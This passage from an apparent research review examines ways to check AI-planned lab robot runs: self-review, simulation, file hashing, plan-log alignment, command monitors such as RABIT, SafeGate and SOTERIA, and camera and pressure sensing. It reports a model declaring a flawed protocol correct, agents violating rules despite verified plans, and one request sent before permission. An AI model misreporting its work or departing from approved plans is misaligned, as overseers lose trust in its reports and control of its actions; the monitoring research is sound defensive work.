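The model's first protocol kept this conflict and added errors. It again failed to open the devices before inserting plates, and it turned some plates the wrong way for their next position. When the researchers prompted it to check for mistakes, the model identified the collision between the two plates and moved the first to a transfer station. That blocked the second plate, which needed the same station. After another review, the model moved the first plate back to the liquid handler.

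In its final review, the model reported that the protocol was correct and ready to run, but the devices were still closed and the plates still faced the wrong way. It had missed these simple problems after solving a more complicated one, even though its instructions described how each device worked. This was one model and one protocol, so it doesn't show how often self-review fails, but it does show that a model's report of no remaining errors is poor evidence that none remain.

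*AutoLabs* reports better results for self-review, though on a different task. It used GPT-4o and o3-mini, both now old models, to plan five chemistry experiments, from simple calibration samples to reactions with timed steps on several plates. The researchers ran 20 versions of the system ten times each and compared the output with procedures they had written by hand.

The study tested two kinds of self-check. A guided check asked about seven common problems in turn, such as inconsistent units, missing delays or the wrong plate. An unguided check gave a model the instructions, the conversation and the finished steps, and asked it to correct any mistakes, up to five times. Guided checks were better at improving the list of steps, while unguided checks were better at correcting chemical quantities. Unguided checks reduced the error in quantities by 37% in the simplest version of the system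 and by more than half in the others, though some of that improvement probably came from using a stronger model for them.

A guided check might also have helped in the PRISM test, where Hsu and colleagues asked only for a general review. "Is every device open before a plate goes in?" is an easy question to add to a list, but as with the AEGIS rules, somebody has to know about the problem before they can write the question.

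Human review also missed errors. An engineer who knew the liquid handler well worked through the five experiments with AutoLabs and corrected many of its larger mistakes, but did not notice missing stirring commands, stirring speeds set for the wrong plates, or an unnecessary delay. Such errors are easy to miss when a reviewer is concentrating on the chemicals, and a simple program could catch some of them.

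Scoring protocols against a reference procedure can penalize valid differences in the order of steps. In one experiment, the models' protocols added water and ammonia last, while the handwritten reference added them first. Both orders were scientifically valid. When the researchers changed the order in their reference, the average agreement in sequence rose from 0.61 to 0.93 for the same model outputs.

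### How well simulations match reality

A simulated run without errors is useful only if the real equipment behaves in roughly the same way. So far, the evidence that it does is good for timing, weaker for fine movements and poor for liquids in wells.

Bai and colleagues compared simulated predictions with physical measurements on a system that pumps liquid through narrow tubes. Their agent, which ran on GPT-6 Astra, built a model of the tubing, calibrated it with sensor readings, and predicted when liquid would reach later points in the system. In 12 tests not used for calibration, each lasting five to ten minutes, the predictions were within 1.4 seconds of the measured times. When the agent added a 45-second pause, liquid flowed past the outlet for 94.5 seconds, compared with a predicted 94.6 seconds. These tests used a single solvent with the reactor's lamp off, so they don't show how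 well the model would predict a chemical reaction.

Robot movements transferred less consistently from the digital twin to the real laboratory. Carrying a plate across the laboratory often worked as it had in the twin, but gripping plates and inserting them into tight holders did not transfer reliably. These actions need millimetre precision, and small errors in the twin's measurements were enough to make them fail, so the robot had to correct its movements using cameras and force sensors. The twin could also go out of date, because it polls each device for its status and some devices failed without reporting an error.

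In PRISM, Hsu and colleagues simulated a PCR protocol and then ran it once on the real machines. The test wells gave a strong signal, the controls stayed at background level, and the readings resembled those from a scientist working by hand. This is encouraging, but by the formula for clean runs, a single success only puts the failure rate below 95%.

Delley and colleagues provide the clearest examples of protocols that passed simulation but gave wrong results. Their agent, which used a preview version of Gemini 4, had to dilute four food dyes by half in each of 11 steps. VERID sends commands to the robot only after they pass its simulation, so this protocol had passed. But for three of the dyes, each physical step diluted the liquid only 1.4- to 1.5-fold. At 1.45-fold per step, the total dilution after 11 steps would be about 60-fold instead of the planned 2,048-fold, and the last well would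 be 34 times too strong.

The robot had moved the right volumes between the right wells, but it was pipetting at the bottom of each well, where the dye had settled in a dense layer. Each transfer therefore carried about 70% of the dye forward instead of 50%. Some tips also pressed against the bottom and became partly blocked. The agent suspected poor mixing, and a human operator worked out the details from video. Raising the tips by 1.5 mm and mixing through the full depth of the liquid brought the dilution to between 1.92-fold and 1.99-fold per step.

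The other example followed from the trough that was too short for eight tips. The robot mixed the dye with seven tips, as the agent had replanned, and the eighth stayed dry. Later readings from the eighth channel were 28% to 47% lower than the rest, so the channel looked faulty. The agent tested this by leaving the first tip dry instead, and the low reading moved to the first channel. The error came from the seven mixing tips. Dye had stuck to their inner walls and washed off into the wells, adding about 5 microlitres to a 12-microlitre transfer. If all eight tips had fitted, they would probably all have carried extra dye, and the wrong readings would have matched.

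Both agents used much newer models than the PRISM test did. But the two papers describe individual cases and don't repeat PRISM's comparison, so they don't show how often current models omit the step of opening a device or how many faulty protocols pass simulation. GPT-5 had already made no errors on PRISM's PCR task, and simple mistakes of that kind may now be rare. The faults that Delley and colleagues found depended on how liquid behaves in a tip or a well, which a better programmer could also get wrong.

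Laboratories can try to close this gap by recording what they learn from physical runs. In another experiment, Delley and colleagues had agents identify mixtures of dyes from camera images. One agent noticed that very small transfers were unreliable and that concentrated dye saturated the camera, and it wrote down limits for both. The next agent received these notes, and its final prediction error was less than a fifth of the first agent's. However, when agents had only one attempt at each challenge, the agent with the notes did slightly worse than its predecessor. The lessons also went into a knowledge base for agents to consult. Unless someone adds them to the simulator's rules, a protocol that conflicts with them could still pass the simulation.

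## Comparing the instructions that run with the plan that was approved

A protocol can pass every simulation and still differ from the one the reviewer approved, because the simulator has no copy of the approved plan. Finding such differences directly requires comparing the plan with the instructions that are about to run or have just run. Software can compare them as whole files or step by step. Another approach tests each command against written conditions just before a machine carries it out, instead of comparing it with the plan.

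### Checking that the file is the approved one

A cryptographic hash shows whether anyone has edited a file, as in Bai and colleagues' check of their quantum-dot protocol. SHA-256, a common hashing method, always produces 64 characters, whatever the file's length. Two different files could share a hash, but the chance of this happening by accident is about 1 in 10⁷⁷.

A laboratory can compute the hash when the reviewer approves the file and store it with the approval. Just before the run, the robot's control software computes the hash of the file it has loaded and does not start the run if the two hashes differ. On the PCR plate, this check would catch someone who edits the approved code to reuse tips because the rack is running low. It also helps against deliberate tampering, provided that whoever can alter the file can't also alter the stored hash.

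A hash mismatch doesn't show how serious the change is. An extra blank line changes the hash, and so does a tenfold error in a volume, so someone has to compare the two versions line by line to see what changed. Even when the hashes match, the robot may not behave as it did when the plan was approved, because much of what determines its behaviour is outside the file.

| What the hash leaves out | How the run can change while the hash stays the same |
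|---|---|
| Values filled in at run time | An operator types 12 samples instead of 8, or the code reads volumes from a spreadsheet that someone has edited |
| Labware definitions | The stored dimensions of a plate put the bottom of each well 1 mm too low, so the tips press against the plastic |
| Calibration offsets | Someone bumps the robot, and the stored corrections for its deck positions no longer fit |
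| Library versions | A software update changes the default for a setting that the code leaves out |
| The physical deck | A technician swaps the DNA and the water |

Laboratories can close some of these gaps by also storing hashes of the spreadsheets and labware definitions, and by recording the library version. Technicians have good reasons to change calibration offsets, so an approved range makes more sense for those than an exact match.

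The physical deck has no file to hash, so a person or a sensor has to check it. *La Agente Óptima* (2026) describes a self-driving laboratory whose software will not start a campaign of experiments until a technician has completed a setup procedure. The technician can do this only on the robot's own computer, not remotely. The software also will not use a robot that has no vials. The setup requirement ensures that someone has gone through the procedure, but a technician who swapped two tubes without noticing would still complete it.

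A hash also can't show that code matches a plan written in prose. The English protocol for the PCR plate and the Python file have unrelated hashes. Each could match its stored hash on the day of the run, even though the code never changes the tip. If the reviewer approved the English version, someone must check the code against it and then store the code's hash. After that, the check doesn't need repeating before each run as long as the hash still matches.

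### When reviewers approve limits instead of a file

Aspuru-Guzik's AI agent chose its own measurements, so there was no complete list of steps to approve in advance. A researcher instead approved limits that the agent had drafted for its campaign. The limits covered the objective, the measure of success, the instrument method, the volume and number of injections, and the wells that the agent could sample. The campaign used a real instrument, which separates the ingredients of a sample and identifies them by mass.

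The agent couldn't send commands to the instrument directly. Software compared each request with the approved limits, then checked that the sample existed, that the method was on an approved list and that the instrument was free. The software rejected 12 requests, all in the first 52 minutes. One was for an injection that the agent requested before the researcher had given it permission to run anything. Later, the agent submitted 13 wells for measurement during a period of almost eight and a half hours without a message from the researcher.

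The limits themselves changed after approval. About 20 minutes into the campaign, the researcher asked for every well to be measured and raised the maximum from 20 injections to 30. The interface had no way to amend an approved campaign, so the new number went straight into the campaign record. From then on, the software compared requests with a limit that nobody had formally approved. An as-built drawing that shows the wrong valve creates the same problem.

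The change did no harm, and the person who wanted it was the one with the authority to approve it. The campaign used exactly 20 injections, which was within the original limit. Twelve more didn't count towards the limit because they took place before approval or during method development. But the case shows that a hash can be used to check limits as well as code. If the software had stored a hash of the limits at approval and checked it before each injection, it would have detected the new number immediately.

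### Aligning the log with the plan

If the approved plan is a list of steps, software can compare it with the execution log. This technique, called conformance checking, comes from process mining, a field that uses computer records to study how organisations carry out procedures such as approving loans or admitting patients.

The software lines up the two lists and looks for the arrangement with the fewest mismatches. A step that appears in both lists, in the right order, costs nothing. A step in the plan with no partner in the log is a skipped step and costs 1. A step in the log with no partner in the plan is an extra step and also costs 1. The worst possible cost is the length of the plan plus the length of the log, which happens when nothing matches. The score, called fitness, is:

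fitness = 1 − cost / worst cost

Suppose the plan for the PCR plate has ten steps. The robot picks up a tip, adds DNA to seven wells, changes the tip and adds water to the control. The faulty code makes the robot use one tip throughout and discard it at the end, so the log also has ten steps.

| Approved plan | Execution log | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Pick up a tip | Pick up a tip | 0 |
| Add DNA to wells 1 to 7 (seven steps) | Add DNA to wells 1 to 7 (seven steps) | 0 |
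| Change the tip | (nothing) | 1 |
| Add water to well 8 | Add water to well 8 | 0 |
| (nothing) | Discard the tip | 1 |

The run has 2 differences out of a possible 20, so its fitness is 0.9. The two differences count equally, though the missing tip change ruins the control and the discarded tip is harmless. A run in which the robot changes tips correctly but fills well 2 before well 1 would also score 0.9, because moving a step counts as one skipped step and one extra step.

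The score becomes less informative as protocols get longer. If a 1,000-step plan produces a 999-step log with one missing tip change, the fitness is 1 − 1/1,999, or 0.9995. A laboratory that accepted anything above 0.99 would accept this run. Reading the list of differences is therefore better than relying on the score. A laboratory can also penalize dangerous differences more heavily and ignore harmless changes of order, but someone has to decide in advance which differences are dangerous and which are harmless.

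Now suppose the code changes the tip correctly but adds 20 microlitres of DNA to each well instead of 2. Every step has the right name and position, so the fitness is a perfect 1.0. To find this error, the software must also compare each step's volume, source and destination. If it counts a transfer with the wrong volume as one skipped step and one extra step, the seven wrong transfers count as 14 mismatches out of a possible 20, and the fitness falls to 0.3. The comparison also needs a tolerance, or it will report a difference between 2 microlitres and 2.01.

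In practice, most of the work is making the two lists comparable. One step in the plan might correspond to dozens of robot commands, as with the washing step that Choi and colleagues expanded into 34 commands. Someone has to write rules for grouping commands into steps, and those rules can hide a fault. PRISM's list of 18 robot actions treats the whole pipetting program as a single action, so a run that never changed the tip would get a perfect score in a comparison at that level.

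A finished log exists only after the run, too late for a check before physical execution. A laboratory can instead align the plan with the commands from a simulated run or a dry run before it loads any real samples. Software could also compare each command with the next step of the plan during the real run. On the PCR plate, it would detect a command to add water when the next step in the plan was to pick up a new tip, and could stop the robot before the used tip reached the water.

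An alignment is only as accurate as the log. Setty and colleagues warn that physical failures missing from the log produce bad data, which a self-driving laboratory then uses to choose its next experiments. Laboratories can check the log against sensor measurements of what the robot did.

### Comparing a run with earlier runs

Many laboratories have no approved plan in a form that software can read, but they do have records of previous runs. Gujarati, Wattoo and colleagues, in *Arming IDS Researchers with a Robotic Arm Dataset*, tested whether these could serve as the standard instead. They spent three months recording commands in the Hein Lab, a chemistry laboratory at the University of British Columbia that uses robot arms. (IDS stands for intrusion detection systems, but the unusual runs in the test were accidents.)

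The software intercepted commands sent from the laboratory's computer to its machines, which included two robotic arms, a heater and stirrer, a syringe pump and a balance for dosing powders. It collected 128,785 commands of 52 types. Passing the commands through a separate computer delayed them by only about 2 milliseconds on average.

For the test, the researchers used 25 runs that they had supervised. In three of them, an arm crashed into another device. They treated the commands as a language and estimated how likely each command was, given the ones just before it. They then scored each run by its perplexity:

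perplexity = (1/P₁ × 1/P₂ × … × 1/Pₙ)^(1/n)

P₁ to Pₙ are the probabilities of the n commands. If each command had a probability of one in four, the perplexity would be 4. A higher perplexity means a more surprising run. The researchers split the runs into a low-perplexity group and a high-perplexity group, and counted those in the high group as unusual.

| Length of sequence considered | Crashes flagged (of 3) | False alarms (of 22) |
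|---|---|---|
| Two commands | 3 | 9 |
| Three commands | 3 | 4 |
| Four commands | 3 | 5 |

Recall was perfect, but there were only three crashes to find. By the formula for clean runs, that result is consistent with a miss rate as high as 63%. Splitting the scores into two groups produces an unusual group even when every run is normal, which may explain some of the false alarms.

In long runs, perplexity has the same weakness as fitness. Suppose a run has 100 commands, each with a probability of one in two, so its perplexity is 2. If one of the commands instead has a probability of one in a thousand, the perplexity rises only to 2.13.

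The method uses command names without their parameters, so it couldn't detect a tenfold volume error. Its standard for a normal run also differs from an approved plan. The researchers counted a run as normal if nothing crashed, including one that a researcher stopped because the arm had the wrong gripper configuration. Under a comparison with the plan, that run would count as having the wrong setup. Conversely, a new experiment may look unusual even when it follows its plan exactly.

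Some crashes are hard to detect from the commands. In one of the three crashes, an arm hit the syringe pump at the very end of a run. In a separate comparison of how often each command appeared, that run was at least 90% similar to the normal runs of the same experiment.

### Testing each command before it runs

The same laboratory later tried stopping bad commands instead of looking for them afterwards. Wattoo, Vitis and colleagues (2024), in *RABIT, a Robot Arm Bug Intervention Tool for Self-Driving Labs*, describe a monitor that uses the earlier software to intercept commands. For each command, RABIT goes through these steps:

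1. It checks the command's preconditions, which are facts that must be true before the command is safe. For example, a device's door must be open before an arm reaches inside.
2. If the command moves an arm and a simulator is available, it checks the path for collisions.
3. It works out what state the machines should be in afterwards, then lets the command through.
4. It asks the machines for their actual state and compares this with the expected one.

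If any check fails, RABIT stops the experiment and alerts the user. It has 11 general rules and four specific to the Hein Lab. The general rule about doors would have stopped the PCR protocols that five of the six language models first wrote for PRISM. The lab-specific rules transfer less well. One forbids adding liquid to a container that has no solid in it, which suits the Hein Lab's experiments but would stop preparation of the PCR plate at the first well.

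To test RABIT, a collaborator played the part of an inexperienced programmer and made 16 potentially unsafe changes to the laboratory's scripts. The tests used two inexpensive real arms surrounded by toy devices and cardboard models. RABIT caught eight of the 16 changes at first, 12 after the researchers modified it, and 13 after they added the simulator. It raised no false alarms.

The first result, 50%, is the best guide to how RABIT would handle unfamiliar faults, because Wattoo and colleagues made the later improvements after seeing which faults it had missed. They warn against treating any of these figures as the detection rate in ordinary use.

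RABIT protected equipment better than it protected experiments. Before the simulator was added to the test, the modified version caught all six faults that could have broken expensive equipment, but only one of the three that would just have wasted material. In one of the faults it missed, the script left out the command to pick up a vial, and the arm continued without one. RABIT could not detect this because the gripper had no sensor.

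Two other failures are relevant to anyone who compares commands with a plan:

- When a script sent one of the arms to a position it couldn't reach, the arm ignored the command without reporting an error. A list of the commands sent would have included a movement that never happened.
- RABIT at first missed collisions between the two arms, because each used its own coordinates and converting between them gave an average error of 3 cm. The researchers' solution was to let only one arm move at a time, or to give each its own space.

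The RABIT monitor needs an accurate description of the laboratory, and that description can itself contain errors. A Hein Lab researcher spent about three hours entering the equipment details, then about four hours debugging with the developers. One mistake was a position entered as negative that should have been positive. Once RABIT was working, it caught every unsafe action the researcher tried.

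Checking each command added about 0.03 seconds without the simulator and about 2 seconds with it. The simulator check more than doubled the time per command, mostly because the simulator opened a graphical display every time.

### Conditions written for one task

General rules can't cover everything that matters in a particular experiment. *Pre-Execution Safety Gate & Task Safety Contracts for LLM-Controlled Robot Systems* (Obi, Venkatesh and colleagues, 2026) proposes writing a separate set of conditions for each task. Its system, SafeGate, is for robots that help people at home. A language model first lists the hazards in a spoken or written request, such as a request to carry hot coffee to a child. Conventional code then authorises the task, rejects it or asks for more information.

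If the code authorises the task, it assembles a task safety contract from human-written templates. The contract contains three types of condition. An invariant must be true throughout the task, a guard must be true before a particular action, and an abort condition stops the robot as soon as it becomes true. For the PCR plate, an invariant might be that no well is too full. A guard might require an unused tip before the robot adds anything to the control, and an abort condition might be that the arm has hit something.

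Before the robot moves, SafeGate checks its plan against the contract by working out what state the room would be in after each step. During the task, it checks the guards before each action and the invariants afterwards. Once it finds a violation, it rejects every later action, so the model that planned the task can't override the halt.

In a benchmark of 230 tasks, SafeGate authorised 77 of 83 safe tasks and none of 100 unsafe ones; the other 47 were ambiguous. It also blocked all 30 hazardous tasks in a household simulator. These are good results for a first gate, but they don't show that the contracts work, because the benchmark tested only the decision to authorise a task, and in the simulator SafeGate stopped every task before it needed a contract. Obi and colleagues tested the contracts on a real robot, but they report only that the results were encouraging, not how many violations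 they planted or caught.

### Stopping one action or the whole run

Wattoo and colleagues point out that stopping an experiment may leave an arm holding a volatile chemical where someone could bump into it. A monitor that blocks only the offending action sometimes avoids this problem.

*ROSMonitoring in Action* (Paltrinieri and Ferrando, 2026) presents a monitor that checks goals against rules in ROS 2, a widely used software platform for robots. In ROS 2, an "action" is a task that takes time, such as driving across a room. One program sends a goal, another accepts or rejects it, and progress reports follow until the task ends. The monitor sits between the two programs and rejects any new goal that breaks a rule. To stop a goal the robot has already accepted, the monitor has to cancel it, because blocking the messages would leave the robot moving.

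The monitor was tested on a simulated robot with wheels and an arm. Separate programs controlled the driving and the arm, and neither received information about what the other was doing. Under the monitor's three rules, the robot may drive only with its arm folded or in a carrying position, and it may not start a new arm movement or open its gripper while driving.

In one scenario, the robot was carrying a box five metres and received a command to open its gripper after two metres. It dropped the box when running without the monitor, but with the monitor it kept hold of the box and continued to its destination. In the other scenario, the monitor blocked an arm movement while the robot was driving. These demonstrations show that the monitor can work, but they covered only one violation of each of two rules, which is too few to estimate how often it would fail. Neither scenario tested what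 happens if the robot tries to drive with its arm in an unsafe position.

The monitor made a separate benchmark about 6.5 times slower at the median, but the benchmark used very short calculations and no robot. The typical delay was between 5 and 17 milliseconds per action, depending on the amount of data. That would hardly matter for a pipetting step that takes several seconds.

### Checks before a run and during it

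A check before the run can't detect something that goes wrong later, such as a person walking up to a moving arm. In *Harnessing Embodied Agents*, Qin, Luan and colleagues (2026) compared checks before each action with monitoring during it. They gave a simulated arm on a mobile base a set of permissions and limits, then introduced violations at random. The prior checks stopped 96.2% of unauthorised actions. Systems with only these checks detected none of the violations that began during an action, while a system with a runtime monitor detected 61.3%.

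In the simulation, the monitor detected each violation with a probability that the researchers had set in advance. These probabilities averaged 60%, so the 61.3% figure doesn't measure how well a real monitor would perform. Qin and colleagues acknowledge this and show how the results change with the probabilities. The other systems were bound to score zero, since they didn't look for violations during the action. The monitor did worst when people came too close, detecting 24.8% of these violations. It looked for them only in the setting designed for workplaces shared with people.

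An experiment with software agents gives better evidence that a sound plan isn't enough. In *SOTERIA*, He, Desai and colleagues (2026) had language models carry out customer-service tasks such as cancelling flights. A model first wrote a plan, and a program tried to prove that every path through it obeyed the airline's rules. The model then did the task, using the plan as a guide. The researchers added the parts of the system one at a time and counted rule violations over 50 tasks.

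| Parts of the system in use | Violations by GPT-5.4-mini | Violations by Gemini 3 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Plan without verification | 13 | 27 |
| Verified plan | 10 | 24 |
| Verified plan made from pre-checked parts | 12 | 22 |
| The same, with a check on every call | 0 | 0 |

Verifying the plan removed only a few of the violations. The program couldn't fully verify every plan, but this was probably not the main reason, because 65 of 68 plans made from pre-checked parts passed in full in a related test with GPT-5.4-mini. Most of the 12 violations therefore probably happened because the model departed from a sound, approved plan, though the approval came from a program instead of a person.

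The researchers counted violations of the same rules that the monitor enforced, so the zeros in the last row are less impressive than they look. They had to write those rules by hand or correct a model's version, and they fixed some mistakes they found while going through the results. But the monitor didn't just block everything. The share of tasks that the models completed without a violation rose from 50% to 60% for GPT-5.4-mini and from 38% to 62% for Gemini 3 Flash, because the plan helped them find another way forward after a blocked call.

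Monitors of this kind have more trouble with missing steps than with wrong ones. In another test by He and colleagues, one rule required the agent to read a file back after writing it. If the agent skips that step, there is no command for the monitor to block. SOTERIA therefore checks the plan for required steps in advance and looks for unfinished ones at the end. Aligning the run with the plan finds a missing step without a special rule for it.

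### What each study compares

These studies all concern the gap between what someone intended and what a machine does, but they use different standards to judge the machine.

| Study | What the software checks | What it compares this with | Setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aspuru-Guzik | Each measurement that an agent requests | Limits that a researcher approved | Real laboratory instrument |
| Gujarati and colleagues | The order of command names | Earlier runs | Recordings from real robots |
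| Wattoo and colleagues | Each command and the resulting state of the machines | Safety rules and the expected state | Real arms and a simulator |
| Obi and colleagues | The request, the plan and each action | Hazards and safety conditions for the task | Simulation, and a real robot without figures |
| Paltrinieri and Ferrando | Each new goal | Three safety rules | Simulation |
| Qin and colleagues | Each action, before and during execution | Permissions and limits | Simulation |
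| He and colleagues | The plan and each software call | Written policies | Software only |

Of the seven systems, only Aspuru-Guzik's uses something that a person approved for the particular experiment, and that was a set of limits. None of the seven compares a list of steps that a person approved with the log of a physical run.

Safety rules and comparisons with the approved plan catch different faults. If the plan sends a robot arm into a closed device, a safety rule will stop the arm, but a comparison will find nothing wrong because the code matches the plan. If the plan specifies 5 mg of powder and the code dispenses 8 mg, a rule that allows up to 10 mg will let the command through, and only a comparison with the plan would find the error. Radiotherapy departments make this kind of comparison when they check a treatment machine's log against the plan a clinician approved for the patient.

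## Measuring what the robot physically did

A run with a perfect execution log can still leave wells empty. Suppose the PCR robot fails to pick up the fresh tip for the control well. It moves to the water, works its piston, moves to the control well and works the piston again. Every command finishes on time and the log matches the approved plan, but the robot has transferred no water to the well.

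Even the positions in a log are partly inferred. *RoboCulture* (2025) describes a robot arm that handles a pipette for cell biology experiments. The robot can calculate its gripper's position from its joints, but it can't directly measure where the end of the pipette tip is. If the tip is crooked, the log can show it inside a well when it actually missed.

Finding these faults requires a measurement that doesn't rely on the robot's own records. Most such measurements happen during or after the run. They can save the rest of a plate or keep a bad result out of the data, but by the time a sensor detects an empty tip, something has already gone wrong with the real sample. They serve as a second check before the real run only if the laboratory makes them on a trial run.

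### Pressure, weight and dye

Liquid handlers that monitor pressure have a sensor in the air space between the piston and the liquid. According to Hamilton, which makes such machines, the pressure normally starts at atmospheric, falls as the piston pulls back to draw up liquid, then rises and settles slightly below atmospheric, because that difference holds the liquid in the tip. A clot makes the pressure dip much further. If the tube runs out of liquid, the pressure ends up higher than it should, and foam makes the pressure erratic.

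To use these curves, a laboratory records good transfers at each volume and sets upper and lower limits around them. Documentation from the laboratory software company UniteLabs describes one mode that only stores the curve and another that compares it with the limits in real time and stops the plunger if the pressure goes outside them. Pressure monitoring made robots acceptable for some work that laboratories had kept manual. In Genetic Engineering & Biotechnology News (2010), the contract laboratory Enthalpy Analytical explained that it hadn't trusted robots with blood plasma until monitoring let it verify each transfer.

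A pressure curve doesn't identify the liquid, though. Water and a dilute DNA solution flow almost identically, so if a technician has swapped the two tubes, both transfers will look normal. The reused tip in the PCR example would go undetected too, because it fills and empties properly.

A simpler method is to weigh the container. A microlitre of water weighs a milligram, so the increase in weight can show how much liquid was added. But weighing a whole plate gives only the total. If one well receives 4 microlitres and its neighbour none, the plate weighs the same as if each had received 2.

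Hospital pharmacies weigh one container at a time. *Impact of technology-assisted versus manual sterile compounding on safety and efficiency* reports that a workflow with weighing detected errors in 18 of 1,565 withdrawals from drug vials (1.2%), while the manual workflow detected 5 in 1,350 (0.4%). People drew up the drugs in both workflows, so the manual one probably missed some errors. The withdrawal errors ranged from 88% too little to 14% too much.

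A plate reader can measure how much light a coloured solution absorbs, which shows what reached each well. *Construction of a Calibration Curve for Lycopene on a Liquid-Handling Platform* describes using lycopene, the red pigment in tomatoes, to study errors on industrial machines at the London Biofoundry, one plate at a time. The dye usually replaces the real sample, so this test belongs in a rehearsal. It can expose a recurring fault, such as the poor mixing that Delley and colleagues found with dyes, but not a tip that blocks the next day.

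### How AEGIS watches a pipette

The OT-2 robot has no pressure sensor, so Setty and colleagues added a camera. AEGIS, their system for checking protocol code, has a second part that watches the run:

1. A webcam takes one picture a second. Software uses the robot's command times to choose four pictures for each well, showing the tip as it draws up liquid, carries it, dispenses it and lifts away.
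2. A detector finds the tip in each picture. The software crops the picture around it and shrinks it to 48 by 48 grey pixels, which gives 9,216 numbers per well.
3. A statistical model tries to rebuild those numbers from 15 patterns that it learned from 26 normal wells. (The technique is principal component analysis.)
4. The software calculates an anomaly score from the difference between the real pictures and the rebuilt ones.
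5. Wells with a normal score pass. The rest go to a vision-language model, an AI model that takes pictures as well as text. It judges the four pictures from three points of view, and if any of the three judgements is "fail", the software pauses the robot.

The score in step 4 is:

score = Σ (xᵢ − x̂ᵢ)²

Here xᵢ is the brightness of a pixel and x̂ᵢ is its rebuilt value. The model was not trained on images of liquid left in a tip after dispensing, so it rebuilds them badly and the score rises. Changes in lighting can also double the scores from one day to the next. The first six wells of a live run therefore set the normal range, on the assumption that nothing went wrong in them.

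Setty and colleagues first tested the scorer offline, without the vision-language model, on plates it had not learned from. It caught 23 of 36 planted failures and raised 6 false alarms on 10 normal wells.

| Planted failure | Caught |
|---|---|
| Tip dispenses 25% of its liquid | 3 of 3 |
| Tip dispenses 50% | 2 of 3 |
| Tip dispenses 75% | 1 of 3 |
| Other partial dispensing, including build-up in a reused tip | 11 of 15 |
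| Tip dispenses nothing | 5 of 6 |
| Air bubble | 1 of 6 |

The scorer did better when more liquid stayed in the tip. Bubbles were hard to see from the side and hard to produce on purpose, so some of the deliberate ones may have been too small for the camera to detect. With a smaller pipette, overall recall fell from 64% to 31%.

Setty and colleagues report an F1 of 0.71 for the scorer, but flagging every well would have given 0.88, because there were 36 failed wells and only 10 normal ones. The scorer flagged 64% of the failed wells and 60% of the normal ones, so an alarm was very weak evidence of a failure. The underlying scores were more informative, with a failed well scoring higher than a normal one about 80% of the time. The weak point was the threshold, which came from a single normal well on each plate.

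### Live runs on a real robot

In the live tests, Setty and colleagues planted one failure per run and did five runs per condition. They compared the normal system, in which the scorer selects which wells go to the vision-language model, with a version that sends the model every well after the first six.

| Failure | Liquid | Scorer chooses wells | Every well sent |
|---|---|---|---|
| No tip | Red dye | 5 of 5 | Not tested separately |
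| Partial dispensing | Red dye | 3 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| Partial dispensing | Yellow dye | 3 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| Partial dispensing | Water | 0 of 5 | 1 of 5 |
| Tip draws up nothing | Red dye | 3 of 5 | 2 of 5 |

Sending every well helped when leftover dye was visible in the tip, but not when the tip had drawn up nothing, because a tip that never filled looks the same at the end as one that emptied correctly.

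The water result matters most for the PCR plate, where the liquids are usually clear. A better camera would help only a little, because a transparent liquid in a transparent tip has almost no contrast from the side. The monitor would probably detect a missing tip at the control well, but not a tip that delivered only half the water.

Five runs are too few to estimate recall precisely. By Setty and colleagues' own intervals, true recall could be as low as 57% where the system made five catches out of five, and anywhere from 23% to 88% where it made three. All the runs used one robot, and the team had already changed the calibration and moved the failed well following an earlier trial. The results show that the system can catch a missing tip or leftover dye, but not how often it would do so in another laboratory.

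The robot took about 13 seconds to stop after a failure. Capturing the pictures took 4 seconds and the vision-language model took another 5.5. The robot then continued until it could next pause, which was when it dropped the tip. If a protocol uses one tip for several wells, the robot may reach the next well before it receives the alarm.

### Why the scorer can't stop the robot by itself

In ordinary use, most wells are fine. The share of alarms that are real depends on the recall r, the false alarm rate f and the share of wells that fail, b:

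share of alarms that are real = rb / (rb + f(1 − b))

Suppose 1% of wells fail, which is close to the error rate in the pharmacy study. Out of 10,000 wells, 100 fail and the scorer catches 64 of them. It also flags 60% of the 9,900 good wells, which is 5,940 false alarms. About 1 alarm in 94 is real, hardly better than the 1 in 100 expected from picking wells at random. On a 96-well plate, a scorer with these rates would stop the robot about 58 times.

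The 60% false alarm rate comes from only ten wells, so the true rate could be far from that. Even at 31%, roughly the bottom of the 95% interval, only about 1 alarm in 50 would be real.

A second stage therefore decides when to pause. In the live system, the scorer, with its range set from six wells, sent only about 16% of wells to the vision-language model, which cut the estimated cost to $1.63 per plate from $10.33 for checking every well. The second stage still has to be very accurate. If the whole system catches 64% of failures and 1% of wells fail, it would need a false alarm rate of about 0.65% for half of its pauses to be real. By the formula for clean runs, demonstrating that rate would take roughly 460 normal wells without a false pause. The live tests produced a false pause on a normal well of water.

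### Other monitors and their error rates

Some other camera monitors have much lower error rates, usually on narrower tasks. *Data-Centric Visual Development for Self-Driving Labs* (Liu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes a monitor that checks only for air bubbles. The robot holds each filled tip in front of a fixed industrial camera with a black background, which adds at most 3 seconds per transfer. On 480 real pictures, the software missed one of 255 bubbles and raised one false alarm on 225 clean tips. Training it only on AI-generated pictures lowered accuracy from 99.6% to 85%.

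*BioMARS* (Qiu, Huang and colleagues, 2025) uses two stages to check a robot that grows cells. The first compares pictures with stored examples of each action, and a vision-language model then reviews anything unusual. The second stage cut the false alarm rate from 8.7% to 1.4%. But its reported precision and F1 imply a recall of about 70%, compared with 94% for the first stage, so it missed more faults.

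Lin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *A VLM-based Method for Visual Anomaly Detection in Robotic Scientific Laboratories*, showed that a camera monitor needs information about the plan, because a tube on a rack may be correct before one step and wrong after it. GPT-4o judged 42% of laboratory pictures correctly when it was given only a general description of the experiment, and 79% when it was also given the current step, what to check and what a fault would look like. The reported false positive rate was 16.8% and the missed detection rate was 3.0%. These must be shares of all the pictures, because together with the 79% accuracy and the 1% of uncertain answers they add up to about 100%. If half the pictures were normal, as in the full collection, GPT-4o raised a false alarm on about a third of the normal ones.

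| Monitor | Recall | False alarm rate | Real alarms if 1% of cases fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Setty and colleagues, scorer alone | 64% | 60% | 1% |
| Lin and colleagues, GPT-4o with full instructions | About 94% | About 34% | 3% |
| BioMARS, first stage | 94% | 8.7% | 10% |
| BioMARS, after the second stage | About 70% | 1.4% | 33% |
| Liu and colleagues, bubbles only | 99.6% | 0.4% | 69% |

The last row is uncertain because one false alarm in 225 pictures is also consistent with a false-alarm rate of 2%. At that rate, only about a third of alarms would be real.

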